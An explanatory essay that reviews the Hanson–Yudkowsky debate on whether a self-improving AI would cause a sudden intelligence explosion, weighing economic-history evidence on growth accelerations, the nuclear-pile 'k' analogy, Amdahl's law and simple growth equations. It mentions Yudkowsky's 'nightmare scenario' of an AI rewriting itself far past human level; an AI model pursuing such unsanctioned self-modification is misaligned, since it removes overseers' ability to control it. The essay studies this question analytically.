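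Another commenter doubted that knowledge and cognition are separate, and suggested that they might be different views of the same thing. In a computer, programs are a kind of data. When a person copies something she has watched someone else do, she has also taken in something that is partly data and partly program. The commenter added that humans can pass knowledge to one another but not cognition, and that this limit need not apply to AIs.

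Yudkowsky had partly conceded this in the post. He wrote that in an AI the line between knowing facts and knowing procedures is blurred in theory, though in practice one can often tell the algorithms from the content. A further comment describes how the line might disappear: an AI that had learned to recognise dog breeds could trace the steps it was using, write them as efficient code and add the code to itself, making something it had learned part of how it thinks.

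The distinction between learning and self-rewriting is clearer for people than for AIs. In people, it roughly separates what one person can teach another from what she can't, which is enough to support a claim about the history of science. In an AI, ordinary learning might gradually become self-rewriting. Yudkowsky's forecast doesn't require a sharp line between the two, but without one it is harder to say when the new kind of loop would begin.

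### Did science reach the meta level?

In June 2008, Yudkowsky seemed to describe science both as leaving the meta level unchanged and as sometimes changing it. He wrote that discoveries build on discoveries while the brain runs "untouched in the background", but also that once in a while "a few tiny little changes manage to hit back to the meta level", giving sex and science as examples. In December he stressed that inventing science leaves the cognitive level alone.

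The two statements are consistent once there are more than two levels. Science changed the procedure people follow when they investigate something, but not the brain they use to follow it. In June, Yudkowsky had to count both as "meta". In December, he gave the procedure its own level, metaknowledge, and said that science and professional specialisation had "changed the exponents of our progress", meaning that they had made progress itself go faster.

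His other remarks from the period support this reading. On 21 November he wrote that modern societies invest too little in "meta-level improvements", and gave the example of prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Hanson is one of their best-known advocates. By Yudkowsky's own usage, a better institution for finding things out could therefore be a meta-level improvement. He claimed that the meta level had been "almost entirely" protected, not that culture had never reached it.

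But the five-level scheme needs an extra premise, that the cognitive part of the improver has much more influence than the part culture changed. One could argue under the two-level scheme that almost nothing in the past had changed the improver, whereas a self-improving AI would. That argument no longer works with five levels, because culture has clearly changed part of the improver. The cognitive part might have much more influence because it is nearer the root of the tree of causes.

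Yudkowsky did not think that an innovation's position in the tree determined the size of its effect. Hanson had read the June post as ranking innovations by how "meta" they were, and had compared that ranking with the historical record. Yudkowsky replied that he believed nothing so simple, and that some object-level innovations are enormous because they open up many others. He admitted that whether the first cells counted as a meta-level change was "a matter of taste", and when he came to DNA he joked that "our abstractions are already breaking down". Hanson agreed that meta innovations might be bigger on average, but thought several other features also helped predict an innovation's effect.

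### What depends on the word "recursive"

On 4 and 5 December, Hanson and Yudkowsky tried to define their main term, "recursion". Hanson had taken it to mean that one kind of growth makes other kinds easier, and he asked for a better definition if this was wrong. Yudkowsky said that a recursive version of a process adds a feedback loop from the final output of a chain of optimisations to the structure of an optimiser near the start. For example, minds make minds where evolution used to make them.

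Hanson answered that his examples also contained new loops. Cheaper transport, for instance, allows a more specialised economy, including specialists who improve transport. Yudkowsky's definition seems to exclude this loop, because better roads do not change the structure of the minds that design them. Anyone who treats the economy as the optimiser can still count it, because better roads change the economy's structure.

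Yudkowsky then described recursion as a way in which two versions of a system could differ, rather than something true or false of a single system. His test for a strong loop was to give researchers much better or much worse versions of their own product and ask whether their progress changes tremendously or only slightly. Hanson said that he didn't know where to draw the line between "tremendous" and slight, or how to apply the test to realistic models.

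Hanson and Yudkowsky already agreed that culture contains feedback loops and that an AI able to redesign itself would be something new, so whether to call human history "recursive" is mostly a question of wording. Whatever word they used, they would still have disagreed about how much changes when a mind starts to alter its own learning algorithms. To settle that factual question, they needed some way to decide which concepts to trust.

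### Tested concepts and new ones

Hanson argued that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, so we should insist that they prove useful on familiar cases before we rely on them for remote ones. Growth economists had spent decades testing their concepts this way, but nobody had done so with Yudkowsky's idea of optimisation.

Yudkowsky asked what an observer following this rule could have predicted about the arrival of human intelligence, using only concepts that had proved themselves before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make decent predictions. The concession is important because Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would be the same sort of event, but it doesn't show that untested concepts would have done any better.

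Yudkowsky also argued that past data can fit several concepts equally well. Under Moore's Law, for example, chips have improved exponentially both with the passing years and with the time researchers have spent thinking about them. We can't tell from the historical record which description is right, because researchers have always thought at about the same speed.

He made the same complaint about a well-known model in growth economics, in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. Combining N ideas three at a time gives N(N−1)(N−2)/6 possible combinations, so a hundred ideas would give 161,700. The model implies that there will always be more ideas than people to explore them. Yudkowsky pointed out that this conclusion was the only part of the model that the data could support, and that many other accounts of where ideas come from would lead to it too. Hanson replied that every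 model has unrealistic parts, and asked whether Yudkowsky was really concluding that his own concepts were just as good.

Hanson had written a paper on economic growth with machine workers, using a standard model in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that it treated machine minds as cheaper workers and left out the possibility that they might think faster than people. Hanson said that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky replied that these are not interchangeable, because a hundred times as many researchers would not get as far in a year as the original team would in a hundred years.

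In all the data that growth economists have used, the workers had human brains. Nobody has therefore tested whether a single quantity of labour is still a good simplification when minds differ in speed or design, or whether such differences would dominate everything else, as Yudkowsky believed. Hanson's concepts have a better record, but it comes from cases in which the speed and design of minds stayed constant.

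### Ngo's criticism

The AI researcher Richard Ngo took up the question of abstractions again in 2021, when he and Yudkowsky published a series of conversations about advanced AI. Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early writing had focused too much on one very powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself, and too little on how messy such abstractions become in the real world. He was thinking of the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. That success had shown that AI could become much more capable without rewriting itself.

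Yudkowsky agreed that deep learning had surprised him, but he disagreed about what his mistake had been. He compared himself to someone who studies how a company can expand its app to a million users, when the company will fail much earlier because it can't hire enough programmers. The theory may be sound, but the company never reaches the problem it addresses. In 2008 he had looked for the strongest argument against Hanson and missed a duller one, that researchers might make rapid progress just by using ten thousand specialised chips.

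Ngo thought this difference was mainly semantic. Yudkowsky insisted that making a wrong argument about the right subject is a different failure from making a right argument about the wrong subject, and that the two have different lessons. Ngo pointed out that an argument about the future has an unstated premise, that nothing else will make its central concept much less relevant. If that premise is false, the argument is wrong as a forecast even if it is right about its own subject. Yudkowsky replied "Sure", and added that he had learned to state such premises aloud.

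In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said he had always presented self-improvement as the way an already capable AI would go much further, never as the way AI would reach human-level generality. His 2008 writing only partly supports this. On 3 December that year, he listed several paths that AI might take. In one, which he called the "major nightmare scenario", an AI less intelligent than its programmers improves itself to the level of a very smart human and then far beyond. In another, programmers with only a partial understanding of intelligence push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI contributes little to its own improvement. Yudkowsky considered this second path less likely and wrote that it "would count as a hit against me to some degree". Deep learning's progress up to 2021 looked more like the second path.

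## Did history speed up when people found better ways to innovate?

In his June 2008 post, Yudkowsky made a claim about the past as well as a forecast. He wrote that after a change reaches the meta level, as sex and science did, "everything proceeds faster from there." If so, history's great accelerations should coincide with better ways of innovating. Hanson checked this the same day in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*.

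### Hanson's test

Hanson sorted innovations into three tiers, in what he took to be Yudkowsky's order of importance:

1. A new kind of optimiser takes over. His cases were natural selection, human brains with culture, and an AI that can fully redesign itself.
2. An existing optimiser starts to work better. Cells and sex did this for natural selection, and writing and science did it for people.
3. An ordinary invention opens the way to other inventions.

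He then worked out what this ranking implied about growth in capability, which he measured by population and resource use. Growth should have jumped most when natural selection began and when human culture began. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought much smaller jumps, and other inventions smaller ones still.

For the distant past, Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5 billion), single cells with a nucleus (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction among such cells (1.1 billion) and many-celled animals (0.6 billion). Perhaps two of the five, presumably cells and sex, belong in the second tier, and none belongs in the first. The beginning of human culture is far less noticeable in the record than any of them. Hanson conceded that the fossil record is too poor for a close match, and concluded only that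 it doesn't strongly support the ranking. Fossils may not justify even that conclusion, because they preserve new kinds of body, and culture could transform what people did without changing their skeletons much.

Hanson put more weight on recent history. He found that the growth rate had jumped by a similar factor at each of the last three great transitions (the arrival of humans, farming and industry). On Yudkowsky's ranking, the arrival of humans should have produced a much larger jump than the other two.

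### Three jumps of similar size

The figures behind this come from Hanson's earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He fitted a few growth modes to estimates of the past two million years of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. These are his preferred estimates from a May 2000 revision, with the growth of animal brains added for comparison.

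| Growth mode | Time to double | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The similarity is striking but less solid than it looks. Hanson got his figure for the jump at the arrival of humans by comparing the growth of the human economy with the growth of the largest animal brains, and he warned that the two aren't directly comparable. Yet the test of Yudkowsky's ranking depends mostly on this jump.

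Nobody has seen the world economy double in 6.3 years, the figure given for industry. It was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explained the gap by saying that the world was only halfway through a slow change from one mode to the next. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. At that pace, industry has so far sped growth up by a factor of about 50, not 140. Hanson also tried a simpler model in which industry arrives in two smaller steps, with doubling times of 58 and then 15 years. It fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. So whether the three jumps were of similar size depends partly on which model is used.

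The data are poor because nobody measured the output of the ancient world. The economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population, using a rule that links income per person to how fast the population was growing. For most of the past ten thousand years, his population figures come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which drew on a single 1978 compilation by McEvedy and Jones. Angus Maddison, who produced the other main long-run series, relied heavily on the same compilation for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Agreement between the two series is therefore weak confirmation. De Long cautioned on the Equitable Growth website that the closeness of his population figures to other people's "does not mean that the estimates are correct". In a discussion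 of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had modelled the series called the data "so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to an ordinary verbal argument.

It isn't certain from data like these that growth rose in separate jumps. Roodman fitted a single curve in which growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger. He estimates that the growth rate rises by about 46 percent with each doubling of world product. In his plot, the shifts to farming and industry appear as "gentle undulations". If he is right, there are no sudden accelerations to match with particular inventions.

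But part of the record fits Hanson's account better. In Kremer's table, world population rises from 7 million in 4000 BC to 220 million in AD 800, doubling about once every thousand years, or slightly faster. The growth rate fluctuated without any clear upward trend, even though the population became thirty times larger. On Roodman's curve, the growth rate would have increased several-fold. The lack of a clear trend is what we would expect within one of Hanson's growth modes, but it doesn't independently support his doubling time of 909 years, which comes from much the same numbers.

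### What caused farming and industry?

Hanson's test also depended on what caused farming and industry. He took Yudkowsky to be attributing farming to writing and industry to scientific thinking, and he thought both explanations were wrong.

Writing and farming appeared at roughly the same time on the scale of human history. But few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Hanson thought it more plausible that people had slowly accumulated ways of managing plants and animals, until they knew enough to stay in one place and live off the land around it.

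The dates support his view. By about 5000 BC, populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals had already been growing for several thousand years. This was well before the oldest known writing, which dates from the late fourth millennium BC. Population growth also didn't speed up once writing existed. In Kremer's table, it averaged about 0.07 percent a year between 4000 and 3000 BC, and slightly less in each of the next two millennia.

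As for industry, Hanson wrote that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places and wasn't particularly useful by itself. He guessed that the key was networks of specialists who worked somewhat like scientists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. In his growth paper, he had noticed that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. So science was growing at an industrial pace long before the economy was. He called this only weak evidence. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so some measure of science was likely to match whatever pace the economy later reached.

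A network of specialists is itself a better way to innovate, which is a difficulty for Hanson because it puts the network in the second tier of the ranking he was attacking. If he is right about industry, the best-documented acceleration in history did come from a meta-level improvement, though not the one he thought Yudkowsky had in mind. That counts against the sharp ranking of tiers but is compatible with the broader idea that history speeds up when people get better at innovating.

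Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't thought of farming when considering major innovations. In a comment under Hanson's post, he worked out how it would look from his point of view. Discovering that seeds grow into plants didn't directly affect how people think. But farming then produced perhaps a hundred times as many people, who may have thought slightly worse than hunters because they were badly fed. Tax collectors took the farmers' surplus crops, which led to governments, cities and specialised professions, and people in cities then invented writing.

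In November Yudkowsky added another route, from farming to writing. Farmers stay in one place and do the same things every year, so they can trade repeatedly with the same people. This trade creates debts, and people developed writing from the records they needed to keep of them. He called such a chain a cascade. He doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing and telephones. He thought one person who spends her whole life on a subject was a bigger gain than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then.

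Yudkowsky agreed that farming came first, and credited writing and specialisation with what happened later. Hanson replied that by "farming" he meant whatever had caused growth to speed up a hundredfold around that time. He accepted that writing was part of the cascade but found it implausible as the main cause. Specialisation seemed more plausible to him, though he still found it hard to see as the main cause.

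### The wolf that hunts better

Yudkowsky's main objection was that Hanson had measured the wrong thing. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10 percent more energy a day and is 20 percent better at hunting. It will replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the same amount of meat will feed about 9 percent fewer wolves. Someone who judged evolution by counting wolves would see a decline, even though evolution had produced a better hunter.

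He thought human history was full of similar cases. Many innovations may have been deadlier weapons, which don't increase the population. Or a factory owner may spend millions to cut costs by 30 percent and end up no richer, because he has to pass the whole saving on to customers to stay competitive.

Yudkowsky wanted to measure how quickly a process finds better designs. For natural selection, he would look at how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He expected that sex had shortened this time and let species maintain more genetic information despite harmful mutations. But he wouldn't guess whether sex should have led to more species or fewer. He said that predicting fossil patterns from a theory of how evolution works is difficult, even for biologists.

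This is a good objection to Hanson's data in particular, since De Long's estimates for most of history are largely restated population figures. It is also a problem for Yudkowsky, who had no measurements of the quantity he cared about in human history. Hanson told him that if he couldn't connect his concepts to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that how closely a theory had to fit the past depended on what it was used for. Predicting the next doubling time would require a close fit, but he thought a much looser one was enough to ask whether a self-improving AI would happen to fall in the narrow range where growth stays smooth. That answer assumes the range is narrow, which Hanson disputed.

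Yudkowsky also replied that meta-level changes are rare, so ordinary innovations that make further innovations possible must account for most of the record. Meta-level changes are rare in biology because a mutation that would speed up evolution over the next thousand generations will die out unless it also benefits its carriers in the next couple. In Yudkowsky's view, little changed at the meta level between the first sexually reproducing animals and the first humans, even though brains were improving throughout.

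He added that progress can accelerate exponentially without any meta-level change if each discovery brings more good discoveries within reach. He argued that history has proceeded almost entirely without recursion, and that an AI would add it.

Hanson asked why, if past accelerations had no relation to meta-level changes, we should worry that a future meta-level change will cause one. This was a fair response to the June post, which did tie the pace of history to such changes, but it is weaker as evidence about AI. There have been very few meta-level changes to examine, and by Yudkowsky's account even science had only a shallow effect on the brain. We can't learn much about the effect of a large change from a few small ones. For the same reason, Yudkowsky couldn't claim that the historical record supported him. Both agreed that how "meta" an innovation is is only a partial guide to how much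 it will matter.

### More people with the same minds

Economists have since found better ways to test whether improvements in innovating speed up growth, and whether growth can speed up without them. Kremer showed how growth could speed up without such improvements. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and that everyone can use each invention. Following Malthus, he also assumed that better technology made populations larger but not richer, because families grew until incomes fell back to subsistence. Together these assumptions imply that a population twice as large will grow twice as fast.

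The broad record fits. In 1700 the world had 610 million people, and the population was growing by 0.33 percent a year. In 1960 the population was about five times as large and growing about six times as fast. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those that started with more people had faster growth in both population and technology. This comparison is a useful check because it doesn't rely on a single history of the whole world, although few societies have been so completely cut off.

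Kremer's curve fits poorly for the farming era between 4000 BC and AD 800, and it broke down again in the later twentieth century as people became richer and had fewer children. World population growth has fallen from 2 percent a year in the 1960s to about 1 percent. In 1960, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended a similar accelerating curve into the future, and it reached an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer also offered a fuller model in which population growth slows as incomes rise.

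The loop between population and invention, one of Hanson's examples, doesn't require anyone to get better at inventing. If this loop accounts for most of the acceleration in human history, we can learn little from that acceleration about what happens when the inventor improves. That helps Yudkowsky, who had said that most of history worked this way, but it also means he can't cite the acceleration as a sign of what better thinking can do.

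### The printing press

Printing is a better test of meta-level improvement than farming, because it made existing knowledge easier to access without directly producing more food. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not.

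Dittmar found that the cities that adopted printing grew no faster than others during the fifteenth century, after he allowed for differences such as size and location. In the sixteenth century they grew by an extra 0.19 log points, which left them about 21 percent larger than similar cities without an early press. Because printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway, Dittmar also looked at each city's distance from Mainz. The first printers had learned the trade there and spread outwards, so cities closer to Mainz were more likely to get a press early. Before printing, distance from Mainz had no clear relation to a city's growth. When he used only the differences in adoption that this distance could explain, the estimated effect rose to 0.58 log points, or about 78 percent. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg gave no such result.

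The larger estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice as large. The gains were also concentrated in ports. Elsewhere, cities with an early press had only a small advantage, which could be due to chance. Dittmar attributes this to printers selling commercial arithmetic textbooks and bookkeeping manuals, which were most valuable to merchants in long-distance trade. He thought print probably did less to spread industrial techniques, because these usually travelled with skilled workers.

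More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants. A city could grow because of its press while Europe as a whole grew no faster. Dittmar argued that presses hadn't slowed the growth of cities without them, but economists haven't detected an effect of printing on overall productivity or income per person. His results are good evidence that better access to knowledge made particular places more prosperous, but they don't establish that it raised the growth rate of the world economy, which Hanson's test was about.

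Printing also did surprisingly little to improve printing. The method of casting metal type remained a trade secret for almost a century, and the first known printed instructions for it appeared in 1540. The technology stayed largely the same from 1500 to 1800. Other changes had to come before many people could benefit from printing. In *Language, Knowledge, and Growth*, Binzel, Link and Ramachandran found that the share of titles in spoken languages instead of Latin rose from around 30 percent in 1500 to almost 60 percent in 1600, following the Reformation. They also found that this shift made more knowledge available in cities.

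### Subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*

Some evidence from France supports Hanson's guess about specialists. In the mid-eighteenth century, French writers began publishing the *Encyclopédie*, a huge collection of scientific and technical knowledge. One publisher kept a list of subscribers to its most popular edition. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) used the list in *Human Capital and Industrialization* to estimate how many scientifically minded people lived in each of 193 French cities.

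Between 1750 and 1850, when France was industrialising, cities with many subscribers for their size grew about 0.3 log points more than cities with none. The average city grew by 0.37 log points. Between 1700 and 1750 there was no significant difference. Neither literacy nor overall book sales consistently predicted a city's growth, although more literate regions tended to have higher incomes. So growth seems to have depended on a small group of people with advanced knowledge.

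The edition came out in 1777–79, after industrial growth had begun, so growth might have created the subscribers. Squicciarini and Voigtländer repeated the analysis with scientific societies that existed before 1750 and got similar results. In a survey of about 14,000 French firms from the 1840s, they also found that firms in areas with many subscribers were more productive, but only in the industries where British patents showed rapid innovation.

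This fits Hanson's view that a scientific way of thinking was not much use by itself. The cities with many subscribers had been producing more than their share of scientists for centuries, but they grew faster only after 1750. However, much of the new technology came from Britain, and French manufacturers brought over more than 10,000 English artisans to help them use it. The results may therefore be better evidence of who could adopt inventions than of who could make them. Squicciarini and Voigtländer don't claim that the subscribers were the fundamental cause of growth, since a region's culture or institutions might explain both their numbers and the growth.

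### What a growth curve can reveal

Growth has sped up over the very long run, so people weren't simply adding the same percentage to their stock of technology every year. But this doesn't show that discoveries increasingly helped people make further discoveries, because Kremer's growing number of inventors would also speed up growth. Steady growth wouldn't rule out such feedback either, since better methods may be just keeping pace with harder problems.

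Even if larger populations did grow faster, we still don't know whether knowledge was helping people find more knowledge. In Kremer's basic model, an invention raises technology by a fixed percentage, so inventions add more as technology improves. He also considered the opposite extreme, where each invention adds the same fixed amount and existing technology doesn't help inventors. Population growth would then rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population instead of in direct proportion, so an eightfold increase in population would make growth about four times faster instead of eight. Kremer considered this more general version of the model consistent with both modern and historical data.

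Economists usually assume that productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows exponentially. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it grows by steps of about the same size. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it reaches 200 after fifty years, and its growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. At a steady 2 percent, it would reach about 270. They also found that professional forecasters' predictions match the additive pattern.

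This is some evidence for Chollet's claim that progress has been linear, and against the view that each advance makes the next one proportionally larger. It doesn't refute Hanson's growth modes, because total output also grows when there are more workers and machines. Better ways of innovating could still matter. Philippon's earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (2022), suggested that productivity in the distant past followed a series of straight lines with different slopes. A new way of organising inventors could be one reason for a steeper slope, although the change in slope doesn't identify its cause.

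A direct test would have to count how many new discoveries each discovery leads to. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that economists rarely tried this because discoveries are all different and have no common unit. Hanson and another commenter pointed him to a field that studies where growth in knowledge comes from, and he withdrew his remark that economists treat the source of ideas as a black box. But the lack of a common unit is still a problem. Population, city size and productivity measure what people did with their discoveries, and a discovery that feeds a million people may lead to no others.

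## When do improvements lead to further improvements, and when do they run out?

Yudkowsky uses k, a symbol borrowed from nuclear physics, for the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. In his ebook with Hanson, he explains it with the story of the first artificial nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in k made the difference between a reaction that died away and one that kept growing.

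### Fifty-seven layers of uranium

In 1942 Enrico Fermi and his team stacked layers of uranium and graphite in a court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which hit other uranium atoms and split them too. Here k is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. Adding uranium raises k because each neutron has more atoms to hit before it escapes. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers.

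On 2 December, with the fifty-seventh layer in place, the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile a little at a time. Each time, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another foot and predicted that the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later. Those fourteen doublings increased the count roughly 16,000-fold.

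The pile's k was 1.0006. If it had been 0.9994, one fission would have led to about 1,700 fissions in all (1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)) before the chain died out. At 1.0006, the sum grows without limit.

Yudkowsky (2013) adds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the reaction's speed depended on when neutrons were released. Most are released as soon as an atom splits (prompt neutrons), but about 0.6 percent come later, as the fragments decay. Counting only the prompt neutrons, the pile's k was 0.9946, so the reaction needed the late ones to grow and could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. It would still have taken about 1,160 rounds of fission to double, but each round would have been over a thousand times shorter.

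The comparison between a nuclear pile and AI is loose, because a pile repeats the same reaction, whereas nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Yudkowsky suggested ignoring the differences between a self-improving AI's improvements and asking what its k is, meaning how many further improvements each one leads to on average.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates programmers' code into machine code, and an optimising compiler also makes the result run faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, it can optimise itself. This usually helps only once, because the faster version uses the same methods and would produce the same code if it compiled itself again.

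Yudkowsky noticed a possible exception. A compiler might have so many possible improvements to search through that it has to stop when its time runs out. A faster version would get further. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent faster, and 20 percent more searching finds 20 percent more improvement. The second pass then adds a fifth of 20, which is 4 points, and the third adds a fifth of 4:

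20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 + … = 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25

The total gain goes from 20 percent to 24 and then 24.8, but never passes 25. The gains form a geometric series, in which each gain is k times the one before, and here k is 0.2. If k were 0.9, the same first gain of 20 percent would lead to a total approaching 200 percent, and if k were 1 or more, the total would grow without limit.

Even 25 percent is probably too high. A search tends to find the biggest savings first, so a fifth more searching would usually find less than a fifth more improvement. Yudkowsky himself called the assumption unrealistic.

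### Why Engelbart's tools did not run away

Hanson's parable about UberTool, a company that plans to take over the world with tools that improve one another, is also about k. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Aid can form a cycle, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the cycle is short and the aid is strong, all the tools may improve quickly together. Hanson thought such bursts of improvement usually ran out soon.

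Hanson considered Engelbart's team a fair test because it had almost everything UberTool's plan required. Engelbart had foreseen in detail what computer tools would look like, and a skilled team worked on them for years. Yet the tools didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He couldn't think of a small team that had suddenly become powerful by improving its tools.

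Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He took the comparison more seriously after reading part of Engelbart's 1962 paper and seeing that Engelbart wanted computers to make people smarter. But he thought Engelbart had misjudged which parts of thinking take the most effort. For example, if Engelbart expected cutting and pasting text to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 percent. Most of the work is in thinking of good sentences and arguments, and a mouse doesn't improve the parts of the brain that do this. Yudkowsky said there might have been something to worry about if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

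Engelbart's team also relied on other people's progress. If a team produces only 1 percent of the advances it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile in which only 1 percent of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction. He thought the team would have fallen short even with its own chip factory and power station, because using computers to make better computers did not help enough to keep k above 1.

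Both explanations fit what happened, and we can't tell from a single failure which mattered more. An AI that did its own thinking would remove the obstacle Yudkowsky described, but it would overcome Hanson's only if it could also produce the thousands of small insights that normally require a community.

### What share of the work gets faster?

Kaj Sotala gave a numerical example of this argument in his summary of the debate. If one part of a system accounts for 5 percent of its performance, making that part 50 percent better improves the whole by 2.5 percent. If the part accounts for half, the whole improves by 25 percent, which is much more likely to lead to another improvement.

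Sotala also pointed to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a program runs when several processors can share only part of its work. If a fraction f of the work goes n times as fast, the whole job goes

1/[(1 − f) + f/n]

times as fast. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a new tool makes 5 of those hours go 1.5 times as fast. The 5 hours shrink to 3.3, the job takes 98.3 hours, and the team works 1.7 percent faster. Even a tool that did this part instantly would make the team only 5.3 percent faster. If the tool helps with half the job, the team becomes 20 percent faster, and a perfect tool would double its speed. These figures are lower than those from Sotala's simpler calculation, because working 1.5 times as fast cuts the time by only a third.

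In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might advance the field fifty times faster. By the same law, this would be true if thinking took up about 98 percent of research time. If half the time went on waiting for experiments, the same researchers would make progress only about twice as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the job the same way. In practice they would rearrange it to make more use of whatever had become faster. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he told Chollet that smart agents find ways around bottlenecks.

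### Engineers who run on their own chips

Tim Tyler had told Yudkowsky that Moore's Law was already recursive, because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or were given sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the time it took chips to double in power would change from eighteen months to something like nineteen with the older computers, or seventeen with the newer ones. If so, very little of the improvement in chips was going back into improving chips.

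He didn't work at Intel and said he was ready to be corrected. One commenter replied that engineers needed the latest computers to simulate the next generation of chips. Phil Goetz, who commented as Phil_Goetz6, strongly believed the bottleneck was getting such small circuits to work reliably.

Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were software emulations of human brains, running on the chips they designed. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next eighteen months of work take only nine months of ordinary time, and the next take four and a half. The total is

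18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

This geometric series also converges, but its terms are times instead of gains. Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. In Yudkowsky's notation, the speed of computers used to be e^t, where t is ordinary time. Once the engineers run on the chips, the speed is e^y, where y is the time they have experienced, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at t = C.

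Physical limits would stop this long before infinity, but setbacks would pass faster. Suppose the engineers started at human speed in 2008 and, after twelve years of their own time, chips stopped improving for a decade. By then they would be thinking 256 times as fast, so the decade would last about two weeks for everyone else.

Yudkowsky said none of this was realistic. He had to assume that robots, factories and customers sped up along with the engineers. If factory work still took nine of the eighteen months, a doubling would take at least nine months, however fast the engineers thought. Hanson called the model extremely stark because it left out things that even the simplest growth models include.

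### Flatline or foom

Yudkowsky used bonds to explain the mathematics behind his forecast. Someone who owns a $10,000 bond that pays 5 percent a year, and who spends the interest, receives $500 every year. Her total receipts after t years are y = mt, where m is 500. If she buys more bonds with the interest, her income grows with her holdings. Then dy/dt = my, where y is now the value of her bonds and m is 0.05, and the value grows exponentially, as e^(mt). After fifty years of spending the interest, she would have received $25,000 and would still own one bond. If she had reinvested the interest once a year, she would own bonds worth about $115,000.

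More generally, Yudkowsky replaced y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y). He used equations like this to show why a future with an extra feedback loop might not continue past trends. He didn't think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving them.

Yudkowsky argued that once an AI rewrote itself, its progress "should either flatline or blow up", and that anything in between would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

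We can test this claim on a simple family of equations, dA/dt = A^p, where A is a system's ability and starts at 1. The exponent p determines how strongly ability affects the speed of further improvement. Doubling ability doubles the speed if p is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if p is 0.5.

| p | Ability after time t | At t = 1 | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 1 + t | 2 | 11 |
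| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 36 |
| 0.9 | (1 + t/10)^10 | 2.6 | 1,024 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − t/10)^10 | 2.9 | becomes infinite |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | already infinite at t = 2 |

When the exponent p is 0.5, ability keeps growing, roughly as the square of time, and never explodes. For any exponent between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. This range covers many laws of diminishing returns, so ability can avoid both stalling and exploding without following one exact law.

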